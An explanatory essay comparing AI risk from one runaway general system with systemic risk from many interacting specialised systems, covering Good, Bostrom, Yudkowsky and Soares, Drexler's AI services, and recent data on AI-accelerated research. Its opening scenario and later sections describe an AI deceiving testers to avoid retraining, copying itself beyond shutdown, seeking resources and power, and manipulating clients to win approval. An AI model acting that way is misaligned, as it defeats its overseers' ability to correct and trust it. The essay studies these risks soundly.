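# Risks from many interacting specialised AI systems, compared with risks from a single general intelligence

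## Specialised systems, general systems and what a threat model is

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) try to work out how AI systems could seriously harm large numbers of people. Much of their work concerns a single powerful system that its makers can no longer control. A smaller part concerns harm that arises when many systems, most of them unremarkable, affect one another in ways nobody planned.

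Suppose a company trains one system that plans, writes software and argues better than anyone on its staff. Training has left the system with an aim the company did not intend. Through months of testing, it gives the answers the testers hope for because it predicts that they would retrain it if they discovered the aim. Once the company connects it to the internet, it copies itself to rented servers, and the staff cannot switch it off.

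Now suppose the wheat harvest is poor and no AI system is remarkable. Pricing software at several grocery chains raises the price of bread, with each program reacting to the others' increases. Logistics software sends lorries to the towns where margins are highest. Small shops in the other towns sell less, so a bank's credit model rates them as likely to default, and they lose their overdrafts. Trading programs respond to the rising prices by buying wheat futures, which pushes prices up again. A few weeks later, some towns have very little bread and fewer shops. Every program did what its owner bought it to do, and an engineer who inspected any one of them would find no fault.

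*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), puts these two stories under different causes. The system that escapes is a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues outcomes its makers did not want. Grey and Segerie use the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a system that behaved well in training shows other priorities after release. The bread shortage belongs with what they call systemic risks, which "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". They also warn that the categories overlap, citing an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fitted no single category. The two stories could overlap too, if a system that had escaped its makers exploited a market full of predictable trading programs.

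### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes how a harm could come about, including its cause, the steps that lead to it and the conditions it requires. Computer security specialists have long used threat models. A bank's threat model might describe a thief who tricks a clerk into giving up a password, logs in and sends money abroad, succeeding only because the bank lets one person approve a transfer. With the steps written down, the bank can see where it could stop the theft.

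AI developers adopted much of this security approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes threat modelling for misuse, in which analysts ask who might want to do harm and why, then what a given AI model would let that person do. The answers help them set the level of capability at which the developer needs further safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. Its passage on cyber attacks similarly describes threat models as ways to anticipate how attackers might use AI.

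Both of these uses start with someone who intends harm, but nobody in the bread shortage does. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives policymakers a somewhat wider definition. It covers the ways in which a system could "otherwise cause harm", with or without an attacker, but it still applies to one model or system at a time. The definition that best fits the bread shortage comes from general risk management. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the causal steps from a source of risk to a harm, and adopts a definition in which a source may give rise to risk "alone or in combination" with others. Those steps can run through four companies' software without anyone intending the result.

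The DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah divides a threat model differently in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, into a development model, which describes how powerful AI comes to exist, and a risk model, which describes how that AI leads to catastrophe. Both must be about the same kind of AI, which rules out a common mistake. Someone might start with a good development model of how pricing and credit software spreads through the economy, then attach a risk model in which the software hides its intentions from its owners, even though nothing in how firms build pricing software gives it intentions to hide. It would also be a mistake to describe the training of one very capable system and then assume that it will be as confined as a credit model. Shah concedes in the slides that the field did not yet have compelling examples of either a development model or a risk model.

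### Systems, agents and groups of agents

A specialised system is an AI system built or trained to do a limited range of tasks well. Chess programs and software that sets petrol prices are both specialised systems. Bengio and colleagues call this "narrow AI", and their examples include ranking web search results and classifying animal species. A general-purpose model is a single AI model that can do a wide range of tasks. The familiar kind is the large language model, which learns from large amounts of text and can then summarise a contract, write a computer program or explain a disease.

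The difference between specialised and general systems is a matter of degree. Most people would call AlphaFold 3 specialised, since it predicts the structure of biological molecules. But Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks within biology.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. If someone asks it to arrange a trip, it searches for flights, compares them, books one and puts the dates in a calendar. Researchers differ considerably in how broadly they use the word. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer institute FOKUS in Berlin, applies it to everything from a heating controller to a self-driving car. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for more autonomous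 and goal-directed systems, but notes that the line between agents and other systems is not always clear. Readers therefore have to check whether a finding about "agents" concerns, for example, heating controllers or language models.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another. The agents need not have the same owner, share a goal or exchange messages. For example, one firm's purchasing agent and another firm's sales agent form a multi-agent system when they negotiate a delivery, as do self-driving cars from rival makers at the same junction. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of such systems by the agents' goals and how people intend them to behave. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate their actions (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents that ought to compete may cooperate instead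 (collusion).

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interaction and that nobody finds by examining the members one at a time. For example, a million home batteries might each have a controller that charges the battery when electricity is cheap. If the price drops at two in the morning, every battery starts charging and the local grid fails, though tests on one battery would show only a device that saves its owner money. Darius and colleagues, who also worry about blackouts in AI-run electricity grids, argue that good behaviour in the parts need not produce good behaviour in the whole. Their definition of emergence is stricter, and requires that nobody could *deduce* the group's behaviour from the behaviour of single components. The battery example might not meet it, because an engineer who knew how many batteries there were could predict the surge. The looser definition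 is more useful for safety, because the usual practice is to test products one at a time, and those tests would not reveal the surge even if an engineer could have predicted it.

In AI, "emergent" also commonly describes capabilities that appear unexpectedly in a single model during training. That meaning does not apply to groups.

### Specialised by training and specialised by role

An AI system can become specialised in two ways. Its maker may build or train it for one job, as with a credit model that has only processed loan records. Or someone may take copies of one general-purpose model and give each a different part of the work through its instructions, tools or situation. The usual term for this second approach is role specialisation.

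*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives an example of role-based specialisation in which four agents produce a financial report. Agent A assigns the work and later writes the summary. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and agent D runs code to look for trends. The paper says that no agent could produce the analysis alone, but this is largely because they have different tools. If all four are copies of one capable model, giving agent B the code tool as well would let it do agent D's job, whereas a similar change would not turn a credit model into a logistics planner.

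Evidence about systems specialised by training may not apply to copies of a general model given narrow roles, and vice versa. A system specialised by training is limited by what it cannot do, and a safety argument can rely on that. For example, a bread-pricing program will not write malicious code because it cannot write code. A copy with a narrow role keeps all the abilities of the general model. Its limits are its instructions and permissions, which can fail or which someone can quickly change.

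Copies also resemble one another more than separately built systems do. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage, since copies of one base model may have fewer conflicting aims. But because they are alike, a single flaw could also appear in every copy at once. An experiment in which copies of a language model cooperate smoothly, or fail together, is therefore weak evidence about a market where rival firms built their software from different data.

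A driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues shows how much training can matter. They fine-tuned two versions of the language model GPT-3.5, training each further on a narrower set of examples. One version learned the American practice of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. A separate model described each road scene in words, and the two versions then chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without the extra training.

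The experimenters chose conventions that clash, so the high figure does not estimate how often specialised systems will conflict in practice. It does show that two competent drivers can together block an ambulance. The experiment does not settle whether copies with different roles would do the same. A general-purpose model that has only been told to drive by Indian rules can probably still use the American ones, and one more sentence telling it which country it is in might be enough to prevent the blockage.

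Some systems fall between specialised and general. Fine-tuning is a form of specialisation by training, but a fine-tuned model may keep much of its original breadth. Tomašev and colleagues also point to scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and steers its steps. Scaffolding for one field can make an agent worse at other tasks, making it in effect a specialist even though the model inside is as general as before.

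### AI in use at the end of 2026

Both kinds of specialisation are in everyday use. Narrow systems that predate language models still rank search results, price goods, score loans and trade shares. General-purpose models working as agents run alongside them, and increasingly on top of them.

Large firms report expanding their use of AI agents more than smaller ones do. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly uses AI in at least one business function. Among organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40% reported scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Respondents were describing their own employers, and "scaling" can mean many things. Some of the firms furthest along have narrowed their ambitions.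 *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that Adobe, Salesforce and others found agents worthwhile in fewer, more targeted deployments. This is another example of role specialisation, with a general model confined to a small job because that is where it is useful.

General-purpose models are also adding to the stock of ordinary software. Almost a third of Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software product or feature because it could build one itself with AI coding agents. Some of the software those agents write will presumably be conventional narrow programs.

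Agents work in large teams too. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof, credited to an internal model, that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. The work took about 10,000 agents and 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Early in 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, but gave an economic reason to expect more of them: training a leading model is very expensive, but software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost over millions of instances. Methods for managing such groups have not kept pace. Casper and colleagues list multi-agent systems among the areas where safety practice is least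 settled.

### Two pictures of intelligence

Disagreements about which threat model deserves more attention often go back to a disagreement about what intelligence is.

On one view, intelligence is a quantity that people, animals and machines have more or less of, much as engines have more or less power. A lorry with a stronger engine climbs, tows and accelerates better, and a more intelligent system would likewise do better at mathematics, planning and guessing what its overseers suspect. On this view, it makes sense to ask how far above the human level a system could go. This question is common in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in almost every cognitive task.

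The other view is that an AI system has a set of skills that can improve separately, just as a decathlete may throw the javelin further every year while getting slower over 1,500 metres. Someone who holds this view will ask which tasks a system does well, and will expect its skill at programming to reveal little about its skill at, say, negotiation.

Current AI systems have uneven abilities. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because the same system can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had speeded up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted those fields, where a computer can easily check an answer, and Epoch AI cautions that progress in other skills may not have speeded up as much.

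Facts like these are compatible with both pictures. Someone who believes intelligence is a single quantity can say that a highly intelligent system may still do badly because of specific weaknesses, which developers will fix. Someone who believes in separate competences can accept that many of them improve together for a while, since they all depend on the same computing power and data. How closely test scores move together is a statistical question that researchers have long studied in human intelligence.

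The pictures also do not correspond one-to-one with the two stories about the escaped system and the bread shortage. A lopsided system that was superb at finding security holes and poor at most other things might still escape its makers' control. And if intelligence is one quantity, thousands of copies of a highly intelligent model could still compete with one another, or all make the same mistake at the same time.

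## The case that the danger lies in one general system

The argument that AI could end in one system beyond anyone's control goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

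Later writers doubted that Good's machine would be docile. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), developed Good's idea into an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. They argue that once AI systems are good at AI research, they will improve their successors, and each generation will speed up the next. Almost any goal such a system might have would give it a reason to gather resources and to stop people switching it off. The system that pulls ahead would soon be impossible to catch, and what happens next would depend on its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction as a side effect, because the system would use the planet's energy and materials in ways that leave nothing for people.

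### Intelligence as one number

Good's argument is easiest to state if machines can be more or less intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes that idea precise by defining intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the exchange repeats. In one of the paper's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins the coins if it is right. Always guessing one head is the best policy for fair coins, but a more capable agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

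Their measure adds up an agent's results over every such environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
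- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth.
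- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low. It gets a high reward in chess, a fairly complex environment with a small weight, but can do nothing anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and always picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and none can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment.

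The formula therefore makes intelligence a single number with a maximum. But anyone can combine a list of scores into one number by weighting and adding them, so an agent that is superb at programming and hopeless at negotiation could tie with one that has the opposite strengths. The formula does not show whether real abilities rise and fall together, which is an empirical question. The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that principle as a basis for the definition.

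A high score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also doesn't imply a single machine. They put no limits on the agent's internal workings, so a thousand specialised programs that share one input and one output would count as one agent.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Bostrom expresses the speed of an intelligence explosion as a ratio:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

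Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent. At first it comes from the system's developers and the wider world. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, or roughly how much effort the next gain takes. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself. From then on, every gain in intelligence also raises the optimisation power, and growth will speed up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast.

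Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) examines how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve that intelligence. Part of his evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains are several times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, yet humans can do far more, such as travel to the Moon. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection would not have kept enlarging the brain if the benefits of larger brains had been falling steeply. This evidence is suggestive at best, because our ancestors did not use their larger brains to design better ones.

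A toy model shows how much depends on the returns. Let $I$ be the system's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^a, \qquad I(0) = 1$$

In Bostrom's terms, optimisation power is $I$ and recalcitrance is $I^{1-a}$. As intelligence rises, improvements get harder if $a = 0.5$, stay equally hard if $a = 1$, and get easier if $a = 2$.

| $a$ | Solution | Time from 1 to 2 | Time from 2 to 4 | Time from 4 to 8 | $I$ at $t = 0.99$ |
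|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $(1 + t/2)^2$ | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 2.2 |
| 1 | $e^t$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.7 |
| 2 | $1/(1-t)$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 100 |

The first case is polynomial growth, in which each doubling takes longer than the one before. The second is exponential. In the third, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time and $I$ becomes infinite at $t = 1$. Nothing physical becomes infinitely intelligent, so presumably some limit that the model leaves out would take over before then.

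The model leaves out computer chips, electricity and the fact that some experiments take weeks however clever the experimenter is. It also uses the same $I$ for the ability used to do research and the ability that research improves. If research mostly makes systems better at programming, but the next advance depends on choosing the right problem, the loop is weaker than the equation implies.

The model also assumes that $I$ has meaningful units. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like Celsius for temperature, where a step of one unit always represents the same amount of change. In the explosive case, for example, the same machine could be measured by $J = 1 - 1/I$, which ranks every stage of its progress in the same order but climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1. To call growth explosive, one has to tie $I$ to something that matters in the world,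 such as how many months of human research a system can do in a day.

The equation also doesn't require $I$ to describe a single machine. It could stand for the combined research ability of an industry in which one program designs chips, another cleans data and a third writes code, so this step of the argument works as well for many systems as for one.

### AI systems doing AI research

People debated this for decades with little data. There is now quite a lot, much of it from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve to predict how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.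 As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can run unattended.

Time horizons, the lengths of task that AI models can complete, are growing very quickly. METR's original plot showed them doubling every four months for leading models, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) then added tasks that would take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,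 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found an example of the problem Lewis describes: going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

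Besides completing long software tasks, a researcher has to decide which experiment to run next and what its result means. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on these decisions using eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent did the programming for every model. The study compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts. To reach the same score, the experts needed 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

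By this measure, the leading models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores on the same problems showed no change of pace, so the evidence for an intelligence explosion depends on which measure is used. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the models their problems rather than having them choose, and choosing problems still seems to be a weakness. Newsroom America reported that in one of METR's new tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

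The most direct evidence about the feedback loop comes from METR, which spent months examining Anthropic's research with access to internal data. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), and saw no bottleneck that would stop the rate from rising further. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They now expect an AI researcher better than any human team to arrive in 2027. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR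 discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Sceptics include Naam (2026), whose *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a test with a clear right answer, and people still steer it. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, but that staff still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

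The first step of Good's argument, that AI can speed up AI research, is no longer speculative. There is also some evidence, though weaker, that the growth feeds itself. A rate that has doubled once is compatible with $a$ below, at or above 1, and only a longer record on a trusted measure would show which is correct. These results also come from many instances of general-purpose models working with people, and no single system is improving itself alone.

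### What most goals have in common

Even if AI research speeds up until a system far exceeds its makers in intelligence, that system could be harmless if it had the right goals. Bostrom gives two reasons to doubt that it would. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence does not by itself make a system benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

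A system whose only goal is to shorten hospital waiting lists would still have a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot shorten the lists if someone switches it off. It would also have a reason to seek more computing power, with which it could shorten them faster. If its developers planned to retrain it to pursue a different goal, that would be a loss by the standard of its current one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the goals would be wrong because developers do not write them directly into a modern AI system. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well on the training tasks, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for having surviving offspring but produced creatures that enjoy sweet food and invented contraception.

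Instrumental convergence is strongest for open-ended goals that a system pursues over a long time. A system that only wants one document translated by five o'clock gains nothing from owning a power station, and companies may have good reasons to build systems with more limited goals. Instrumental convergence is also a claim about what would be useful to a system, and a trained system won't necessarily do everything that would be useful to it. Time horizons and TasteVal scores don't measure any of this, since a model could earn the same scores with good aims or bad ones.

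The reasoning also applies to more than one system. Ten systems with ten different goals would each have a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, many of them the same resources.

### How one system could get ahead of everyone

Only the last step requires a single winner. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. A project that used such a lead could create what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top.

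Whether anyone gets that far ahead depends on how fast growth is compared with the gap between rivals. In the toy model, suppose two laboratories follow the same curve, but one starts 0.1 units of time earlier. If $a = 1$, the leader is always about 11% more capable than its rival. If $a = 0.5$, the leader's proportional advantage shrinks over time. If $a = 2$, the leader is 20% ahead at $t = 0.5$ and eleven times as capable at $t = 0.99$. In that case, a head start of a few weeks, which would hardly matter in most industries, could be decisive.

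To gain power over the world, the leader in capability would have to turn even a large lead into money, weapons or control of infrastructure before others reacted. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would find ways to do this that people could not anticipate. The leader could also lose its lead through theft. Lifland and colleagues, who expect very fast progress, think China could probably steal the training methods for an automated AI researcher and perhaps the model itself. METR's evidence is not relevant to the size of any lead, because it compares Anthropic with its own past rather than with its competitors.

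It is also not obvious what counts as one system. In Yudkowsky and Soares's illustrative story, an AI called Sable runs as many instances at once, and the two writers treat it as a single adversary because the instances work towards the same goals. An advantage that would be decisive for a single system would be just as decisive for ten thousand copies of one model, provided that the copies stayed united.

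Bostrom did not think one project was certain to dominate. If AI took decades to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence, he expected several projects to get there at about the same time, with none far enough ahead to dictate to the others.

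## The case for expecting many bounded AI services

Each project Bostrom imagined would still be building a superintelligent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs to build one. Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed.

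Drexler accepts that AI may come to do every task better than people, and that it may speed up its own development with no obvious limit. But he expects these abilities to be spread across a large collection of systems, each doing a particular job for someone. He calls the collection Comprehensive AI Services. "Comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. One of the services is developing new services, so if the collection can't yet do a task, it can produce a system that does. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), sees a parallel with Drexler's earlier career, when he promoted nanotechnology as a precise form of manufacturing rather than a swarm of self-replicating machines.

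### What counts as a service

A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In Drexler's account, services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". A translation service, for example, takes in one text and returns another. The task is bounded, but the system may still know a great deal. Deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering helps a translator of novels and engineering manuals. Drexler thinks a system could have superhuman knowledge of all three and do nothing except translate.

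He supports this with Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which allows a highly intelligent system to have no goal beyond finishing one translation. Such a system would have little need for the intermediate aims on Bostrom's list.

Drexler also argues that training will keep services on task. Developers want systems that are fast and cheap, so any computation spent on something else counts against a design. Well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". Rohin Shah, in a 2019 summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, compares them to racing cars and buses, which engineers optimise for speed or for carrying passengers, not for being good vehicles in general. The strength of this argument depends on the measure developers optimise. If taking extra computing time or misleading a tester raises a system's score, training will strengthen that behaviour.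 Shah allows for this, as he expects a service to lack the usual dangerous subgoals unless they help with its task before the time runs out.

AI developers can separate learning from acting, whereas people do both with the same brain. Developers can train a model, stop the training and release a fixed version, whose behaviour is easier to predict. Shah doubts that this answers the usual worry, because a fixed model with access to an external memory may still learn and plan while it works.

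### Improvement without a self-improving agent

Drexler argues that an intelligence explosion would follow if advances in AI let developers gradually automate every human task. Those tasks include the parts of AI research that people still do, and as developers automated them, each advance would speed up the next.

AI development includes devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these jobs requires competence at all the others. One system might design a faster chip. A second system might use that chip to train a better search program, which then finds a better network for the chip designer. Together the systems improve AI technology, although none of them has altered its own code or has a goal beyond its own job.

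Developing an AI system is also separate from using it. A program that translates letters doesn't need the machinery for building translators, and that machinery works better in one place. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars. If each of $N$ cars learned only from its own driving, they would all learn slowly. A maker that pools their data gathers experience $N$ times as fast, pays for the training once, and can test new software before sending it out. Errors also become rarer. If the maker corrects each new kind of error as soon as one of 10,000 cars makes it, any given car has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that car.

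Drexler's scenario still includes agents, as products that customers order. A customer may want an agent to run a warehouse, and the development services can build one with fixed abilities and a limited job. They could also build an agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals, but Drexler sees little reason to want one. In the usual story of a runaway superintelligence, the system gets good at AI development before it gets good at seizing power. Its makers would therefore already have an excellent AI developer, and could use it to create the services they had wanted from the agent.

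Drexler doesn't think human oversight would slow this process much. People who take part in the research may delay it, but others can set its aims and watch for danger without taking part. Basic research produces algorithms and tools that need not act on the world directly, so he would reserve close human involvement for applications. People would still need a way to monitor research that runs much faster than they can read, and he leaves the details to the safety researchers of the time.

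### Designing a cancer drug

To illustrate how a broad goal could go wrong, Soares once suggested that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to use as test subjects. Drexler answers that no sensible person would organise the work as one task for one system. His accounts of medical research and engineering design suggest what might happen instead if, for example, a group of hospitals asked for a new liver cancer drug.

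The hospitals tell a conversational service what they want, and it asks them questions, such as whether patients need to be able to take the drug at home and which side effects doctors would accept. A second service turns the answers into technical requirements, such as which protein the drug should block, and the hospitals check them. Then one service proposes molecules, another simulates how they behave in the body, and a third scores them against the requirements. These steps repeat many times, and useful results go into a library for later projects.

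Suppose no existing service can predict how the liver breaks down this family of molecules. A development service gathers data, trains a model to make the prediction, tests it and adds it to the loop. Meanwhile, rival services look for flaws in the leading candidates. A model that predicts human approval flags parts of the plan that people would probably object to, such as a trial in patients too ill to give consent.

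People still make the most important decisions. Funders choose which drug candidates to pay for, ethics committees and regulators decide whether human trials can proceed, and doctors and patients decide whether to use the drug. Drexler treats this oversight as part of the work, since laws and institutional rules already require it. Once the drug is on sale, other services monitor side effects and report them to the people designing the next version.

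None of these services has the job of curing cancer or the means to kidnap anyone. A service that planned the whole research programme would be harder to defend. In the discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised the problem that a planning service could finish on time and still return a plan that involved human extinction, or deceiving anyone who might stop it. A person could read the plan and reject it, but someone in a hurry might send it straight to other machines. Shah replied that the dangerous subgoals would then belong to the plan, not the service. This felt to him like an easier problem, though he couldn't really say why.

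### Safety advantages and remaining dangers

Separate components give developers more places to intervene. They can test a component before anything depends on it, limit the information it receives, clear its memory between jobs and have independent systems criticise its proposals. They can also monitor which services a system uses, even if they don't understand its internal workings. In Drexler's example, a system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it tried to use a service to make neurotoxins to put in the food, that could trigger a warning.

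Drexler also suggests how to get advice from a very capable system without rewarding it for manipulation. Let $p$ be the chance that a client accepts some advice and $V$ the benefit if the client does, with no benefit otherwise. A system trained to produce good results will maximise

$$p \times V$$

and can therefore raise its score by being more persuasive. For example, an honest plan might have a benefit of 10 and a 30% chance of acceptance, while a flattering plan has a benefit of 6 and a 90% chance. They score 3 and 5.4, so the worse plan wins. Drexler would train the system on $V$ alone, the benefit *if* the client accepts. Persuasion then earns nothing, and the honest plan wins by 10 to 6.

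Developers might not choose to train systems that way. If their success depends on demand, they have a reason to build systems that give appealing advice. Drexler expects competition to often favour AI that strongly manipulates people's choices, as he thinks it already does. He also expects profitable services that harm the people who enjoy them, such as addictive games, and thinks the policy questions they raise may be intractable. Services that are useful to one person may threaten another's job, privacy or military security, and people who mean harm can use them too. Automated research would make many of these problems arrive sooner than expected.

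The owner of a bounded service may have unbounded goals. Drexler notes that human organisations may use AI services to seek the same power and resources that Bostrom expects an AI agent to seek. Interactions among services could also produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. Somebody may also build an open-ended agent on purpose, perhaps to make as much money as possible. The services would make such an agent easier to build, and Drexler thinks AGI will probably arrive "unless actively prevented".

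Drexler's main protection against such agents is that powerful services could come first, giving people time to prepare defences. Wei Dai asked where this time would come from, since someone could build an agent from services as soon as the services existed. Shah offered one reason for a delay, which was that existing training methods produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and it was unclear how to use them for very long-term planning. He agreed that the arguments weren't strong enough for everyone to accept Drexler's position.

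### Why markets might prefer agents

The hope that AI could be useful without acting on the world is older than Drexler's report. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI". It would work like Google Maps, which finds and displays a good route but lets the user decide whether to drive it. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they are more profitable and more intelligent.

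The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow steps in a process limit its overall speed. If people account for a share $h$ of the time a process takes, then even infinitely fast machines can make it at most $1/h$ times as fast. In Gwern's example, a trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision can at most double its speed. The human share also grows as the machines improve. If a machine spends nine hours on a job and a person spends one hour checking it, making the machine 100 times as fast raises the checking from 10% of the total time to 92%.

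People can also make the results worse. When grandmasters first partnered with computers to play chess, they chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

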